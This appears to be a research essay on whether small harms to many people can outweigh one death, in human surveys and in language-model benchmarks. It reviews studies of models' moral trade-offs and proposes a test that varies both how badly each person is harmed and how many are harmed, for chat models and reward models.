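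The wording of the question may also matter a great deal. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe a 1996 study in which Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 students how many cures for the same cyst and headache conditions would produce the same total benefit as saving ten lives. Only 40.5% said that no number of cyst cures would, and 4.8% said that no number of headache cures would. The two samples differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But Parfit's distinction between the badness of an outcome and the urgency of a claim gives people a reason to answer the two questions differently. Annotators asked which result is better may therefore give different labels from annotators asked what someone should do.

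### Coin tosses, permissions and thresholds

In a second experiment, Kneer and Viehoff tested Kamm's idea that a very small extra benefit shouldn't decide who lives. A cobra has bitten two women, and a passer-by has one dose of antidote. One woman's husband has a mild headache, which the passer-by could also cure if she went to that couple. Participants could choose either woman or a coin toss, and 55% chose the coin toss. When the husband instead faced a lifelong illness that would cause a mild headache about once a week, 22% chose the coin toss and 67% chose to save his wife and treat him.

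People who tossed a coin over the mild headache agree with Kamm's verdict about George's life and Helga's finger. A single score can't fully express that verdict.

*Playing with Trolleys* also found that when a choice affects how many people someone saves, participants thought saving more people was permissible and often desirable, but rarely mandatory, a distinction that comparison labels don't record.

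Voorhoeve's method for deciding which harms are relevant to a death did less well. In Kneer and Viehoff's third experiment, 66% of 138 participants said that no number of severed fingers could outweigh one life. Of these, 41% also said they wouldn't have to give up even one finger to rescue a stranger from a burning building. If they are right, Voorhoeve's method makes a lost finger relevant to a death, so enough lost fingers should be able to outweigh it. Kneer and Viehoff point out that this doesn't refute the method, which depends on which sacrifices people may actually refuse, not on which they believe they may refuse. But a developer who set the threshold by asking annotators what they would have to sacrifice would get a rule that many of them reject.

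Favouring a few people with a lot at stake can be compatible with adding up benefits across people. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* reports that people in China tended to spread small health benefits over many patients but to concentrate large ones on a few. The fitted value of a benefit to one person starts to rise more steeply at about 4.6 years. Adding up these values across patients also favours concentrating large benefits, so an ordinary sum can represent this preference.

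### Why "utilitarian" benchmarks don't settle the question

Most tests of language models ask whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a psychological questionnaire that asks them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Some statements endorse harming people for the greater good, and others endorse equal concern for everyone, even when it requires personal sacrifice.

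| | Harming people for the greater good | Equal concern for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 3.31 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4 | 2.04 | 3.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.97 | 3.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.53 | 3.15 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 2.42 | 6.14 |

Compared with people, most models rejected harmful means more strongly, and many of the smaller ones endorsed equal concern much more strongly. Results were similar on ninety additional statements. These models are now several generations old. More importantly, neither set of statements tests aggregation across unequal harms. Someone can refuse to kill one person to save five and still think that enough football viewers outweigh the trapped engineer.

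*CORDA* (2026) reports a similar split in ten newer models. Every model pulled a lever that killed one person to save five in more than 90% of runs. But models let five patients die rather than kill one healthy patient, even though the researchers had given them the same written ranking of values in both cases. *CORDA* suggests that the models had learned during safety training which outputs get low reward scores, and that this overrode the ranking. Pulling the lever doesn't show that a model adds up harms, since the tie-breaking and balancing arguments also support saving five lives over one.

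Models' answers to these dilemmas can also be unstable. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o endorsed sacrificing one person in a trolley case 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same model endorsed it 14% of the time in response to the same prompt.

Discussion among copies of a model can also shift its answers. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate dilemmas alone and then again after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three copies. When the agent had to harm someone directly, discussion multiplied the odds of a more approving rating by about 1.8, though for GPT-4.1 the change was significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as when the agent flipped a switch.

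Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several, because they give more weight to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found different causes in the models. Some became less sensitive to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to the agent. So the models' shift isn't evidence that they give more weight to numbers in groups. But if a developer lets several models discuss a case before labelling it, their labels may differ from those one model working alone would give.

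In other cases, models are less willing than people to make trade-offs. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models allocating a kidney often refused to weigh a patient's serious crimes against having dependent children or against drinking habits, although people were willing to. This looks like lexical priority between attributes, but the study doesn't test how models or people weigh one person's large loss against small losses to many people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models tend to agree more closely with people about whom a driverless car should spare. However, a model can match average preferences without representing a minority view at all.

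### Do models' choices fit a single scale?

Choices that follow a single scale cannot form cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven values, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety, which made 21 pairs of values. The researchers presented every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices.

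| Pattern | Requirement | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ranking | On every pair, the higher-ranked wrong has at least a 50% chance of being chosen | 36 of 60 |
| Firm ranking | The same, with at least a 90% chance | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The probabilities match random draws from one or more consistent rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, with a weak ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a firm one in 6 of those. In the 24 sets without a weak ranking, the model's more probable answers formed at least one cycle, so no scores could put the favoured answer first in every pair. The other 36 sets fit a ranking, but they might still fail Xing's test, which also depends on how strong the preferences are.

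These models produced a consistent ranking in 60% of sets, far more often than expected by chance. Seven items can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but the 21 yes-or-no choices between pairs can come out in about 2.1 million ways. A model that favoured one side of each pair at random would therefore produce a consistent ranking in about one set in 416.

However, the ranking often depended on which wrong came first in the prompt. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but second from last when the order was reversed.

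Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A reward model trained on labels from such a model could learn a consistent scale that the labelling model never applied in any single set.

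The study provides little evidence on whether these models add up harms, because it varied the kind of wrong, not the number of people harmed. A cycle in the models' choices therefore isn't evidence of limited aggregation. The researchers also read each choice from the probabilities of the first token, with reasoning switched off. Models that can reason before answering may be more consistent. Claude wasn't included because Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities.

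### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about consistency. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, and fitted a utility with some random variation to each state. The largest models' preferences among three randomly chosen states formed a cycle less than 1% of the time.

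The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest. Each set in the transitivity study contains 35 groups of three wrongs. If each group independently had a 1% chance of a cycle, about 30% of sets would contain at least one. Wasson and colleagues found cycles in 40%. This comparison is rough because cycles tend to occur together. Mazeika and colleagues also combined the answers from both presentation orders before testing for cycles, which can hide the effect of order.

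They then estimated how many units of one good a model would trade for another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one life in Japan. The calculation assumes that the utility of $N$ units of a good follows

$$U(N) = a\ln(N) + b.$$

Each additional unit of a good adds less value, but if $a$ is positive the total has no upper limit. Enough of any such good will therefore outweigh a life, regardless of what the model would output if asked about such numbers.

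A good fit over a limited range doesn't justify this assumption. Suppose a model's real score for preventing $N$ headaches is $N/(N+100)$, which never reaches 1. A logarithmic curve can pass exactly through its values at 10, 100 and 1,000:

| Headaches prevented | Score with a ceiling | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 2.14 |

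If saving a life scores 1.5, about 28,000 headaches outweigh it on the logarithmic curve, but no number does on the real score. The comparison of American and Japanese lives shows a different problem, unequal treatment of people who stand to lose the same thing. It doesn't test whether small losses add up to a large one.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models assign a gamble a value closer to the average value of its outcomes. A model that did this exactly could not give anything absolute priority over every risk. But the gambles included outcomes such as a 50% chance of \$100, so they don't show whether a model would choose a fair draw between David and the five.

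The exchange rates change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes under five conditions: with no added context, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of the outcomes barely changed. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the smallest. For money against human life, it was 1.89 times the smallest.

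Shifts of this size could change which harms count under limited aggregation. With the earlier threshold of a quarter, a harm rated at 30% of a death in one setting could fall to 12% in another and no longer count. In a more alarming example from Trhlik and colleagues, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but in none when it was given no setting.

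Methods like these can also misread non-aggregative views. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes fitting utilities to choices between saving different numbers of people, and checks that saving more people from the same country or religion scores higher. A model that followed Taurek could fail this check whenever the larger group didn't include everyone in the smaller one. The method also gives each option half a vote when a model's answer isn't a clear choice, so "either is permissible" looks the same as an even split.

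### A test that varies both stakes and numbers

No published test of chat models or reward models appears to systematically vary both how badly each person is harmed and how many people are harmed. A developer could build one from four cases.

In the engineer case, the number of viewers in the prompt rises from one to ten billion in tenfold steps. Other versions replace missing the football with worse losses, such as a headache, a broken finger or a lost hand. The developer records the number, if any, at which the model stops choosing the engineer.

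The three rescues would prevent one death (A), ten serious injuries (B) or a hundred broken fingers (C). The model compares each pair, and then all three together.

In the sixth-person case, the model chooses between David and the five, between David and the six, and between the five and those same five plus one more. It can also answer that either choice is permissible.

**The lottery.** The model can save David, save the five, toss a coin between them or draw one of the six names.

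With the claim strengths used earlier for A, B and C, the views predict different results:

| View | Engineer against football viewers | Pairs of A, B and C | David or five; David or six; five or six | Lottery case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Switches at some number | B over A, C over B, C over A | Five; six; six | Save the five |
| Score with a ceiling below the engineer's score | Never switches | No cycle | Five; six; six | Save the five |
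| Voorhoeve's limited aggregation | Never switches | B over A, C over B, A over C | Five; six; six | Save the five |
| Strongest claim first, with no tie-break | Never switches | A over B, B over C, A over C | Either; either; six | Any option |
| Taurek | Number makes no difference | Group size makes no difference | Either; either; six | Any option |
| Proportional lottery | No prediction | No prediction | Draw; draw; six | Draw a name |

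The engineer case distinguishes adding up harms from the other views that make a prediction, but only the case with three rescues distinguishes a ceiling from Voorhoeve's rule. When all three rescues are available, someone who adds up harms chooses C, someone who follows Voorhoeve's rule chooses B, and someone who puts the strongest claim first chooses A.

The test should present the options in both orders and report the results for each order before averaging them. It should use several tasks and run each with and without reasoning. The engineer's case needs 11,000 prompts (five kinds of loss, eleven numbers of viewers, five tasks, two orders and 20 repetitions), compared with the 122,500 choices per model that Trhlik and colleagues collected. Scanlon's engineer may appear in the models' training data, so some versions should use unfamiliar settings, such as repairs to a water network.

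No finite test can prove that a model would never switch. A developer can check whether the preference for the engineer is still weakening at the largest numbers tested, and can ask directly whether any number would be enough, as the surveys did. If a model answers "no number" but switches at a million, it isn't choosing according to the principle it stated.

A reward model needs a different procedure because it scores responses instead of choosing between them. The two responses, "free him now" and "wait until the match ends", should stay the same while the number of viewers in the prompt changes. Otherwise a difference in length or tone could affect the scores. If the gap between the two scores keeps shrinking as viewers are added and then reverses, enough viewers can outweigh the engineer in the model's scores. If the gap levels off while "free him now" still scores higher, the scores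 behave as if they have a ceiling.

For the three rescues, the developer compares the scores for recommending B and C, first in a prompt that lists only those two and then in one that adds A. Under Voorhoeve's rule, C should score higher in the first prompt and B in the second. A reward model that ranks B and C the same way in both hasn't learned the rule, even if it predicts labels well on other prompts. Running the same cases on the policy would show whether a distinction the reward model learned survived the second stage of training.
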